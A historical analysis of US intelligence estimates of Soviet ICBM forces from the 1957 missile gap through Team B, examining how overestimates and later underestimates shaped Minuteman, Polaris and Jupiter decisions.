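Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, agreed that the Soviet Union had no crash program but objected to the assumption about its goal. He believed Soviet leaders would not be satisfied with deterrence and wanted "decisive military superiority", enough either to force their will on the United States or to destroy it as a world power. That belief explains most of the difference between his forecast of 640 launchers for mid-1963 and the other agencies' 350 to 450.

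A high estimate of the Soviet force also helped the Air Force argue for more bombers and missiles. A larger Soviet force would give SAC more targets to hit and destroy more of SAC's own weapons in a first attack. Some of SAC's intelligence officers went further than Walsh's staff. According to Kaplan, they gave briefings to prove that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Failing to find the missiles could not disprove this claim, since they might have been well hidden.

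The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, leaned toward 140. By August 1960 the agencies were much further apart. In the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, which had 36 dissenting footnotes, they set out three possible programs that would give the Soviet Union 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy chose 200, Dulles 400 and the Air Force 700. The actual number was 91, so these estimates were too high by factors of 2.2, 4.4 and 7.7.

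Other officials discounted the low figures because the Army and Navy stood to gain from them, but the two services had the better argument. In a footnote of August 1960, the Army objected that the other agencies were setting aside evidence because it was negative, which led to overestimates. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961), the two services gave detailed reasons for estimating only "a few" launchers. The Soviet missile was about twice the size of Atlas and depended on railways, so building many launch sites would have taken a huge effort that American intelligence should have noticed. In other missile programs, Soviet engineers had built a trial launch site at the test range no later than the first operational site. But they probably did not finish a trial site at the ICBM range until late 1960 or early 1961.

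The State Department consistently estimated toward the high end although it had no missiles to buy, so self-interest does not explain its position. In June 1961 it also wanted the agencies to publish the largest force the Soviet Union could have, which it put at 200 launchers, alongside the probable force. Its intelligence chief argued that officials who saw only a probable range of 50 to 100 could not tell whether they could rule out 200. This argument for worst-case planning is reasonable when evidence is this poor, but officials and politicians may quote the larger number without the word "possible".

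### What Dulles told the Senate

In 1959 Neil McElroy, then Secretary of Defense, testified that the Soviet Union "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States in the near future. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. Gates explained that the intelligence agencies now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build.

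Senators suspected that the administration had changed its method to get a lower estimate. On January 29 Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, opened a closed hearing by saying the committees would ask Dulles why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles answered that new evidence mattered more than any new yardstick. He said that 15 of the 21 successful long-range firings had taken place in 1959, in an orderly program. He credited the Soviet Union with "a few, say ten" ICBMs ready to fire, a figure assumed for planning purposes.

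Participants in the hearing mixed up three questions: what the Soviets could build, what they intended to build, and what they had deployed. McElroy had compared Soviet capability with American plans, a comparison that nearly always favors the rival because any industrial country can build more than it has decided to. Gates was right that planners should also ask about Soviet intentions, but the agencies were inferring those largely from their own target calculations. Photographs could settle only the question of deployment, and nobody had found an operational launch site outside the test range.

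Symington and other critics of the administration heard mainly the Air Force's estimates. RAND's analysts did too, because from about 1959 the CIA no longer gave contractors the national estimates. They tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 Soviet ICBMs, which they thought was a cautious assumption. They did not know that the Army and Navy expected about 50.

Eisenhower knew about the U-2 but could not mention it to Congress. When talk of a missile gap began in 1958, he did something few users of forecasts do and checked the forecasters' record, having his staff secretary find out what had happened to the bomber gap they had predicted earlier. Those estimates had assumed a second Bison factory that never existed. Kaplan reports that this finding made Eisenhower confident in resisting the new alarm.

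### The search for launch sites

Dulles was angry about the hearing and ordered a new effort. Inlow told him that no more than 10 to 12 analysts had been working full-time on ICBM deployment. In April 1960 the CIA set up a task force of about 30 people under Proctor. An interagency group examined about 95 suspected locations, many of them from a closely held Air Force list. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and rated four others as possible and none as probable.

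The analysts could explain the lack of photographs, since the U-2 had missed large areas, but they found it harder to explain why there was no other sign of the program described in the estimates. Inlow calculated that such a program would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000, and many factories making equipment.

The agencies nevertheless decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. This is true, but a failed search still counts for something, and how much depends on how thorough it was. Suppose, to take a made-up figure, that U-2s had photographed a tenth of the area where sites were likely. At eight launchers per site, 140 launchers would fill about 18 sites. If they were scattered at random, the chance of photographing none of them would be

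$$0.9^{18} \approx 0.15$$

The failure to find any missile sites would be nearly seven times as likely if there were none as if there were 18. This should have lowered the estimate, though it did not prove that there were no sites.

On May 1, 1960, Soviet air defenses shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. His route would have taken him over Plesetsk and Yur'ya, which later turned out to be launch complexes. In August the American satellite program that the CIA code-named Corona brought back its first film, with more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but by mid-1961 they were good enough to identify launch sites.

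Two other sources made analysts doubt that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM widely. In October 1960 a missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow radio said he had died in an air crash, but analysts noticed unusual flights to the test range, and tests early in 1961 confirmed that a new type of ICBM existed. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who was spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a large ICBM force when he had almost none.

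The agencies still revised their estimate slowly. In June 1961 they cut it to between 50 and 100 launchers, which they described as a general approximation based mainly on their "sense of the tempo of the program". The Air Force estimated at least 120. Most agencies believed they had reasonably good evidence for two to four operational complexes. One of the two locations they named was Polyarnyy Ural, where, according to Parkinson and Potter, construction had stopped in 1959.

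### Ten to 25 launchers

Over the next three months analysts identified three launch complexes in satellite photographs, all still under construction. On September 21 the agencies issued a new estimate that put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961).

The analysts reasoned from the shape of the launch pads. The first Soviet ICBM needed massive pads with rail service, but the new complexes had simple pads in pairs, reached by road. These resembled a pair that Soviet engineers had recently built at Tyuratam, apparently for a new missile. Work on the complex closest to completion, at Yur'ya, had begun in the autumn of 1959 and would not finish until early 1962. Until then, the Soviet Union could have no working ICBM launchers except a few for the first missile.

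By this time the satellites had covered more than half of the area where analysts most expected to find sites. If ten operational complexes had existed, as the June estimate implied, the chance that pictures of half the area would show no more than one of them was about

$$\frac{1 + 10}{2^{10}} \approx 0.01$$

The analysts had found one possible operational complex, at Plesetsk, and reached 25 by allowing for a few more that they might have missed. The true figure was four, so even the corrected estimate was 2.5 to 6 times too high.

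The agencies now believed that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to field only a small number of their first ICBM and continue developing a smaller successor. The first missile flew reliably, but it was enormous, and crews could not leave it fueled for long because its propellant had to stay extremely cold. Soviet leaders had judged it a poor weapon. American analysts could see only that it flew well, so they had assumed the Soviets would buy it in large numbers.

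The Soviet Union did deploy many medium-range missiles. The same photographs confirmed the agencies' estimate of 250 to 300 launchers, most of them aimed at Europe. For these missiles, the analysts had been right that Soviet forces would deploy a missile that worked.

Seeing the sites also made forecasting easier. Construction took about two years, so most of the launchers for mid-1963 would have to be under construction by the end of 1961. In September 1961 the agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again, estimating 50 launchers for mid-1961 and 250 for mid-1963. One of its reasons was that it thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force, which is what Khrushchev's boasts had been meant to make Americans conclude.

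### Did the estimates cause the missile gap?

In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates and attended one of Lanphier's meetings with Dulles, wrote a CIA paper for the director to use with the incoming Nixon administration. He conceded that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" Soviet ICBM prospects and had not found their mistake until 1961. He argued that the estimates "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". He attributed the crisis to the burst of Soviet missile tests and space flights that began in 1957, and to public comparisons of Soviet capabilities with American plans. The agencies had made no such comparisons and had kept their estimates secret.

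The dates partly support the view that the alarm over Soviet missiles did not depend on the intelligence estimates. The Gaither panel reported a month before the agencies' December 1957 estimate, and an Air Force panel had warned of a devastating Soviet missile attack even before Sputnik. Without any estimate, Americans would still have been alarmed in 1957, Khrushchev would still have boasted, and the politicians and officers who benefited from the alarm would have had the same reasons to spread it.

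Secrecy is a weaker defense of the estimates, since officials testified from them and others leaked them. Because nobody could check them, each side could quote the version it preferred, so they did more damage than published estimates might have. Sputnik also cannot explain why belief in a large Soviet missile force lasted four years. By 1959 the slow pace of testing was a reason to doubt it, but the agencies still forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles. Even Dulles, speaking for the administration before the Senate, defended a forecast of up to 200 launchers by mid-1961. Stoertz is probably right that the estimates did not start the scare, but they kept it going into the 1960 election and the Kennedy administration's first budgets.

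## How the missile estimates turned into missiles bought

After Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, by Bird and Bird's count. Most of these programs predated the missile gap. The Air Force had been working on Atlas since 1951, and the Pentagon had approved the Thor and Jupiter missiles in 1955 and the submarine missile Polaris in 1956. So the estimates of Soviet ICBMs can't explain why the United States had missiles, though they may explain how many it bought and how fast.

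### Thor, Jupiter and bombers on alert

In 1957 the United States was still several years from having ICBMs in any number, so the quickest way to threaten Soviet territory with missiles was to base shorter-range ones nearby. The Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter could both fly about 1,500 miles. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Chrysler SM-78/PGM-19A Jupiter Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile*, the Army kept developing Jupiter in case Thor failed. NATO's leaders agreed in December 1957 to accept such missiles, but France refused them. Britain took 60 Thors, Italy 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15.

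Twigg and Scott (2000) describe the Soviet ICBM as "the context and pretext" for the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. They trace British involvement further back. Eisenhower offered Britain the Thor missiles in March 1957, before the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM.

In 1958 the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter thought the rush was partly misdirected. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* he objected to treating the race as a contest to match the other side's striking force, because a deterrent has to survive an attack. Thor and Jupiter stood above ground at known sites, within range of Soviet medium-range missiles, which were numerous, unlike Soviet ICBMs.

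SAC responded more cheaply, by keeping some bombers loaded and fueled with crews close by. It began this ground alert in October 1957, and by 1960 about a third of the force was on it. SAC also spread its B-52s over more bases. In 1961 Kennedy raised the target to half the force, which SAC reached that August. Bombers on alert could take off within 15 minutes, about as much warning as a new radar line in the far north would give of a missile attack. The alert required extra crews and fuel but no new weapon, so SAC could expand it in months and also cut it back. By 1967 the share on alert was about 40 percent.

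### Polaris and Minuteman

Polaris and Minuteman solved the survival problem in different ways. A submarine could stay submerged for weeks with 16 Polaris missiles, which had a range of 1,200 miles. Minuteman, an ICBM, burned solid fuel, so crews could keep it ready in an underground silo for years. Eisenhower's last budget provided for 19 Polaris submarines and about 540 Minuteman missiles, 90 of them on trains.

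Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and evidence against it reached Congress within days of his inauguration. In late January 1961, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a House committee that estimates of Soviet missiles for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700. He favored the middle figure, 450, and pointed out that Eisenhower's program would give the United States 579 by then. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history reports that the committee's Democratic chairman telephoned McNamara to complain that Lemnitzer had made the President and the party look like liars. On February 6, McNamara told reporters off the record that there was no "deterrent gap" and no sign of a Soviet crash program.

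Kennedy ordered faster work on Polaris on January 30, 1961, and on March 28 he asked Congress for another $1.9 billion. He raised the planned Polaris fleet from 19 submarines to 29 and doubled the capacity for making Minutemen. He also replaced the 90 Minutemen planned for trains with 150 in silos, for a total of 600.

McNamara set out the next five years in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written in September 1961. The Polaris fleet would grow to 41 submarines, and six of them with their missiles would cost $1.07 billion, or about $180 million each. A Minuteman in a silo cost only $5.5 million to buy and operate for five years. For the price of one more wing of B-52s with its tankers and missiles, the Air Force could have 250 Minutemen. The argument over numbers was therefore mostly about Minuteman, and McNamara's goal for it kept changing:

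| Date of plan | Minuteman goal | To be reached by |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 600 | Mid-1964 |
| September 1961 | 1,000, including 100 on trains | Mid-1967 |
| Late 1961 | 1,100 | Mid-1967 |
| November 1962 | 1,300 | Mid-1968 |
| September 1963 | 1,200 | Mid-1969 |
| November 1964 | 1,000 | Final |

At the end of 1964 the Air Force had 698 Minutemen in service. The completed force had 1,000 Minutemen, plus 54 of the larger Titan II missiles and 656 Polaris missiles at sea.

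### How an error in the estimate becomes an error in the order

A simple model shows how a bad estimate could produce too many missiles. Suppose planners want $k$ missiles for every launcher they expect the Soviet Union to have when the new missiles enter service. If the estimate for that date is $E$, they order $kE$. If the Soviet Union actually has $S$ launchers by then, they have ordered too many by

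$$k(E - S)$$

McNamara estimated that, once the factories had expanded, it would take about 26 months to get a Minuteman from order to silo. Missiles needed by mid-1963 therefore had to be ordered by about the end of April 1961. In February 1960, the agencies estimated that the Soviets would have 350 to 450 launchers in mid-1963, but the actual number was 91. Planners who wanted one missile per Soviet launcher and used the middle of that range would have ordered 400 − 91 = 309 too many. At $5.5 million each, the extra missiles would have cost $1.7 billion.

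The error grows if planners want to destroy the Soviet missiles and not just match them. General Maxwell Taylor, who succeeded Lemnitzer, estimated in 1963 that destroying one ICBM in a hardened silo would take four to eight American missiles. At those values of $k$, the same mistake leads to about 1,200 to 2,500 unneeded missiles.

In September 1961 the agencies cut their mid-1963 forecast to between 75 and 125, about five months too late for those orders. The model also assumes that officials find it easier to approve missiles than to cancel them. If they have already approved $A$ missiles and the new estimate is $E'$, the planned force becomes

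$$\max(A,\ kE')$$

If 400 missiles are already approved and a new estimate is 100, the force stays at 400. If the new estimate is 600, planners order 200 more. So even if the estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the force can grow but not shrink.

The model fits poorly for mid-1961. The United States had to order missiles for that date by about April 1959, when the agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs. It nevertheless planned only 42 ICBMs and 80 Polaris missiles for mid-1961. The first ICBMs took far longer than 26 months to develop, so Eisenhower could not have matched the forecast at any price. He was also willing to be behind in ICBMs for a while because he had about 1,700 bombers.

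The model seems to fit mid-1963, when McNamara planned to have 363 ICBMs in service, within the old range of 350 to 450. But 213 of them were Atlas and Titan missiles, which Eisenhower had started. Counting Polaris, McNamara planned 507 missiles by then, fewer than the 579 that Lemnitzer had given for Eisenhower's program. Kennedy's speed-up seems to have added nothing by that date. Its effect came later, when the planned total more than doubled to 1,137 in a single year.

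### Did fear of a gap drive the build-up?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* strongly states the common view that belief in a Soviet lead pushed the United States into a sprint for ICBMs that it did not need, and that better intelligence could have delayed these weapons. The article relies on former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg for the claim that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four ICBMs, but the estimate was 10 to 25.

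The claim about delay is weak because the Air Force had put its ICBM program on a crash footing in 1954, three years before anyone talked of a missile gap. The claim about numbers is stronger, but the timing weakens it too. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled finding within three or four weeks of taking office that the gap favored the United States. If he remembered correctly, he knew this before Kennedy's request in March.

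McNamara had another reason to buy missiles. On January 26, 1961, Pentagon analysts briefed him on a study of strategic weapons. According to the Office of the Historian's summary, they expected that the United States could keep a strong retaliatory force even against threats far larger than any in the intelligence estimates. The task force behind the March request drew on this study and wanted more Polaris submarines and Minuteman silos because they would be harder to destroy than bombers on the ground. *Promise and Power*, Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, describes the faster Polaris program as the quickest way both to close the supposed gap and to protect against a surprise attack.

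This reasoning holds whether the Soviet Union was going to have 100 ICBMs or 400, since either force could threaten the bomber bases. It supports putting missiles in silos and submarines, but it doesn't determine whether the United States needed 400 of them or 1,700.

### Why the program grew after September 1961

The ratchet in the model, $\max(A, kE')$, can explain why nobody cancelled the 600 Minutemen that Kennedy had approved by March 1961, but not why McNamara added another 400 after the agencies had lowered their estimate. In December 1963 McNamara (1963) told NATO that the number of warheads on alert had more than doubled in the previous 24 months, nearly all of which came after the correction.

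McNamara justified his plan as a hedge. In his September 1961 memorandum, he estimated that the Soviets had 25 to 50 launchers, more than the agencies' new figure, and expected them to have 200 to 400 by mid-1964. The Air Force thought they might have 850 by then. McNamara reassured Kennedy that even then the two sides would be equal, since the United States would also have about 850 ICBMs. In effect, his plan for mid-1964 matched the highest estimate anyone had offered, although most of the missiles were already on order.

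The same memorandum contains a good argument against buying early. McNamara was confident that the United States would see a larger Soviet force coming in time to respond, because the factories would soon be able to make more than 60 Minutemen a month. A Soviet launch complex took 18 to 24 months to build and a Minuteman took 26. If satellites spotted construction soon after it began, the American response would arrive perhaps two to eight months behind. That lag justifies keeping the production line open, and maybe holding a modest surplus, but it is hard to see how it justifies 400 extra missiles.

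Desmond Ball, an Australian strategic scholar, attributed the number of missiles to political bargaining. His *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), a history of Kennedy's missile program, follows the White House, McNamara, the Air Force and Congress as each pushed for a different figure. Some of Kennedy's staff thought a few hundred Minutemen would be enough. The Air Force wanted 2,600 by mid-1967, including those on trains, and Congress kept voting more money for bombers than the administration requested. In Ball's account, the figure of 1,000 Minutemen was roughly where these pressures balanced, rather than the result of a calculation of military need.

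The Chiefs' recommendations look like the result of bargaining. In September 1961 the Air Force wanted to buy 600 Minutemen in silos the following year and no Polaris missiles. The Navy wanted 160 Polaris missiles and at most 100 Minutemen. The list the Chiefs had to agree on had 300 Minutemen and 128 Polaris missiles. The official history suggests that they reached these numbers by letting each service have what it wanted. After the Chiefs objected that McNamara's calculations were too optimistic, he raised his Minuteman goal for 1967 by 100.

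According to the journalist David Halberstam, White House aides worked out that 450 Minutemen would do about as well as the 950 McNamara was proposing. When Kennedy asked him about it, McNamara agreed but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without a mauling. The story is secondhand, but McNamara's own tables make it plausible. The services' full requests would have cost about $10 billion more over five years than his program, yet in the middle case for 1965 both forces destroyed 80 percent of Soviet urban industry. McNamara used that result to turn down the services, and he could have applied the same test to his own additions.

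McNamara gave another explanation in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967). He said a planner must assume "a worst plausible case" and be able to cope with it. In 1961 the Soviet Union had few ICBMs but could have built many, so the United States insured itself with a major build-up. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. He did not think the 1961 decision had been wrong, given what he knew at the time.

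The information that McNamara said in 1967 had been missing may not have existed. By September 1961 the agencies knew roughly how many launchers the Soviet Union had, but not how many it would build. McNamara had told Kennedy that future numbers depended on decisions that Soviet leaders might not yet have made and that American choices would influence. Satellite photographs could not have shown those decisions. His 1967 account also leaves out the bargaining, and it fits poorly with his earlier confidence that he would get enough warning.

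Years later, in an interview published by the National Security Archive, McNamara described the lead-time model almost exactly. He had looked about seven years ahead, asked what the Soviet Union could build by then, and chosen 1,000 Minutemen. "We were wrong," he said, because the Soviet Union built less than it could have. His account simplifies the record. His goal rose to 1,300 and then fell to 1,000, and in the same interview he remembered the head of SAC asking for 10,000.

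Two other things kept the program going. Missiles were replacing bombers, and SAC was due to retire all of its 1,125 B-47s by 1966. The Chiefs worried about losing them, so the United States would have bought some of the new missiles regardless of the estimates. The Soviet Union was also pressing the West over Berlin in the summer and fall of 1961, a bad time for a Democratic President to announce that he was buying fewer missiles.

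In these years McNamara canceled the train-based Minuteman and Skybolt, a missile launched from bombers, and cut the B-70 bomber to two prototypes despite strong opposition in Congress. All three were still in development, and in each case he could point to a cheaper missile that did the job. The silo-based Minuteman was itself that cheaper missile, so no one could make the same argument against it.

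McNamara stopped the growth by changing the standard for how many weapons were enough. By the early 1960s strategic forces cost $15 billion a year, a third of the defense budget, and Shapley reports that the services were using his own strategy of striking Soviet weapons to justify buying more. Under that strategy, every new Soviet silo required several more American missiles. In 1963 he began to size the force by "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a Soviet attack and still inflict unacceptable losses, which needs far fewer weapons. In his 1967 speech he said that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, at a time when the American alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons.

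From then on, new intelligence hardly changed the number of Minuteman missiles. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected that the Soviet Union would have 600 to 700 launchers in fiscal year 1968, more than the 514 to 582 the agencies had forecast, but McNamara still kept Minuteman at 1,000.

### The Jupiters in Turkey

Turkey agreed in October 1959 to take its 15 Jupiters, but they were still not in place when Kennedy took office. His administration reviewed the plan in the spring of 1961. The missiles were vulnerable and Polaris would soon do their job better, but Khrushchev had just bullied Kennedy at their Vienna summit, and officials advised that cancelling would look weak. UNC Press' *What the U.S. gave up to avert the Cuban missile crisis* summarizes the historian Philip Nash's argument that Eisenhower and Kennedy both had growing doubts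 about the Jupiters but went ahead because they feared for American credibility.

The Jupiters in Turkey, intended as a stopgap for the missile gap, were ready by about March 1962. By then the agencies had known for six months that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs.

That October, American aircraft found Soviet missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much the Jupiters influenced Khrushchev's decision to send missiles there, but on October 27 he publicly demanded that the United States remove the Jupiters from Turkey as part of a settlement. That night Robert Kennedy, the President's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within about six months. According to Hangar 47's *The Other Missiles of October*, the offer would lapse if the Soviet Union revealed it. In public, the United States promised only not to invade Cuba.

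Washington then had to persuade Italy and Turkey to give up missiles it had pressed on them, without letting them suspect a deal. According to the Wilson Center, American officials presented the withdrawal as the replacement of an obsolete weapon. Turkish officials found a missile hidden at sea less reassuring than one on their own soil, so a Polaris submarine visited the Turkish port of Izmir to show what would take the Jupiters' place.

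Crews began dismantling the Jupiters on April 1, 1963, little more than a year after those in Turkey became operational. Britain's Thors left service the same year. Kennedy's advisers kept the bargain over the Jupiters secret for decades. The Joint Chiefs concluded from the Soviet retreat that American missile superiority had deterred Moscow and that the country should preserve it.

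## How the estimates then erred in the other direction

In April 1965 McNamara told an interviewer that there was no sign the Soviet Union wanted a strategic nuclear force as large as the American one. At the time, the Soviet Union had a little over 200 ICBM launchers. Five years later it had about 1,370, some 300 more than the United States. American forecasters, who had overestimated the 1961 Soviet force by hundreds of missiles, underestimated its growth later in the decade by hundreds.

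Few people outside the government noticed the underestimates. By the early 1970s many scientists and journalists believed that the Pentagon always exaggerated Soviet forces and that this drove the arms race. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, pointed out that nobody had checked this belief against numbers, and checked it himself.

### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

From the reports that defense secretaries sent to Congress each year from 1962 to 1972, Wohlstetter collected every long-range forecast of Soviet ICBMs, submarine missiles, heavy bombers and medium bombers that had come due by mid-1972. He left out short-range forecasts that covered only launchers already under construction. He preferred the annual reports to the NIEs because the secretaries used them to justify weapons programs. The secretary had also said that his high figures were above the highest in the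 NIEs, so the reports should have been a good place to find overestimates.

| Soviet force | Forecasts | Middle figure too high | High figure too high | Average middle ÷ actual | Average high ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
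| Total | 51 | 2 | 9 | | |

The low forecast never exceeded the actual number. On average, the middle forecast for ICBMs was a third too low, and even the high forecast was a fifth too low.

These ratios flatter the forecasters, because much of each predicted force already existed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Soviet Union has 900 launchers finished or under construction. The secretary forecasts 1,000 and the actual number turns out to be 1,200. He has predicted 83 percent of the force but only a third of the growth:

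$$\frac{1{,}000 - 900}{1{,}200 - 900} \approx 0.33$$

After Wohlstetter allowed seven months for intelligence to reach the forecasters, their middle estimates included on average 33 percent of the growth in ICBMs and 47 percent of the growth in submarine missiles. Their middle estimates for launchers they could already see were within 3 percent of the actual number.

The 51 forecasts are much weaker evidence than 51 independent forecasts would be, because the same few officials made them, often several in one report, and all the ICBM forecasts concerned one build-up. McNamara's February 1962 forecast of 350 to 650 ICBM launchers by mid-1967 included the actual number, which Wohlstetter gives as 570. Later forecasts got worse as the build-up sped up, and Wohlstetter found no sign that the forecasters learned from their earlier misses.

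### The replies

Wohlstetter's two articles started a long argument in the journal *Foreign Policy*. The argument influenced policy for decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, compared the two countries to apes on a treadmill, each copying the other, and wanted the United States to get off first. The political scientist Michael Nacht objected to Wohlstetter's choice of series and to his measuring an arms race by numbers rather than quality.

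The choice of series matters. A count that starts in 1962 leaves out the bomber gap and the missile gap. It also leaves out missile defenses, which the agencies expected the Soviet Union to build widely in the same years they underestimated its ICBMs. But Wohlstetter was attacking the claim that the United States "invariably" overestimated, and ten years of underestimates refute that. He thought officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low, and sometimes correctly.

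He also did not reach his result by avoiding the intelligence estimates. Raymond Garthoff, who once worked on them at the CIA, later compared them with the ICBM launchers the Soviet Union built. The figures below come from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

| Estimate of | Forecast for | Agencies' range | Actual | Middle ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 | 0.40 |
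| October 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 | 0.47 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 | 0.47 |
| October 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 | 0.62 |

The objection that launcher counts ignore quality is stronger. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967 because it had found that putting MIRVs on its existing missiles was a better way to add warheads. The Soviet Union passed it in launchers, but in 1980 the United States still had 9,200 warheads and bombs to the Soviet Union's 6,000. Paul Nitze, a veteran official who feared Soviet superiority, agreed that the United States had chosen to stress better technology over larger forces, according to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. A launcher count is therefore a poor measure of who was ahead, though it is still a fair test of a forecaster who set out to predict launchers.

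Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, took a position between the two camps. He agreed with Wohlstetter that the phrase "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but he noted that each country watched the other's weapons programs almost desperately.

### Why the estimates were too low

Wohlstetter thought the missile gap was part of the cause, because forecasters who have made a public mistake tend to swing to the opposite extreme. He noted that the missile gap had begun the same way, when the first Soviet ICBM test came earlier than the agencies had predicted and embarrassed them.

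The agencies also assumed that Soviet leaders would settle for a small deterrent. A few hundred protected ICBMs would be enough to destroy American cities after an American attack, so the agencies saw little reason for Moscow to buy more. In March 1963 they reported no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers and expected it to have "some hundreds" of ICBM launchers by 1967 (U.S. Department of State, *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967*, 1963). In their 1965 forecast, they explicitly assumed that Moscow wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent".

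This is usually called mirror-imaging, assuming that a rival reasons as you do. But the United States also wanted mainly to deter, and it was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why that did not lead the agencies to expect a similar Soviet force. They had assumed that Soviet leaders would reason like American strategists who thought 200 missiles were plenty. Their forecast would have been better if they had expected Soviet leaders to act as the American government did.

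Mirror-imaging also explains why the agencies underestimated the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe. In February 1960 they thought the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for medium-range missiles. They raised the expected total to at most 300 in June 1961, to 350 to 450 that September, and to 550 to 650 in July 1962. They reached 700 to 750 only in March 1963, when about 675 were finished or under construction. The actual total was 709. In October 1963 they were still puzzled by the Soviet emphasis on "peripheral areas" and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was behind the times. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces the difference to the two countries' histories. Americans feared a nuclear Pearl Harbor, while Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and worried about armies in central Europe.

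The same habit could produce overestimates. The US Air Force relied on tankers to refuel its bombers in flight, so in 1954 the agencies forecast 850 Soviet tankers by 1959. The Soviet Union acquired about 70.

Budget politics made the underestimates harder to correct. Congress argued each winter about the latest change in Soviet construction, and officials and outside advisers often took a pause in building as a sign that the program was ending. Wohlstetter thought the Russian winter caused some pauses and others came while engineers prepared a new missile. Soviet ICBM launchers increased from 340 in October 1966 to 720 in October 1967. McNamara reported this to Congress and predicted that the program would slow down.

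The CIA largely conceded the error in a February 1976 paper on its record, which Garthoff reprints. Its analysts wrote that the estimators had put too much weight on the difficulties Moscow faced in reaching equality with the United States. The estimators had put too little weight on the political and military pressures in Moscow to keep building, probably because they doubted that going far past equality would have much military value.

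### Team B

By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers that included the physicist Edward Teller, agreed with critics that the NIEs had been underestimating Soviet strategic progress. That August its chairman asked President Ford to order a competing analysis. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to a second request in 1976.

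Bush's staff set up three panels of outsiders, together called Team B, and gave them the same secret evidence that the agencies were using for that year's NIE. One panel studied missile accuracy and another studied air defenses. The third, on Soviet objectives, became famous. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior Pentagon official, attended the panel's first meeting, and Pipes planned to recruit Nitze.

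Officials deliberately chose members who already believed that the Soviet threat was greater than the NIEs indicated. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* says so, and explains that the purpose was to see whether the evidence could reasonably support a more threatening reading. Such an experiment can show that this reading is possible, but not that it is likelier than the official one, because nobody appointed a panel to argue for a less threatening reading.

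In the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), the Pipes panel argued that the agencies had judged Soviet forces by American ideas about deterrence. It said that Soviet leaders did not accept that a nuclear war was unwinnable and were preparing for a third world war "as if it were unavoidable". It also said they might expect to have enough superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. The panel saw no sign that the needs of the civilian economy would limit Soviet strategic forces.

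Events went against nearly all the specific forecasts, as Garthoff showed once the records were open:

- **Bombers:** The panel expected 500 Backfire medium bombers by 1984, and the Soviet Union had 235.
- **Missile defense:** It expected a mobile ABM system, which the Soviet Union never fielded.
- **Mobile missiles:** It worried that the Soviet Union would convert its new intermediate-range missiles into ICBMs, and the Soviet Union converted none.
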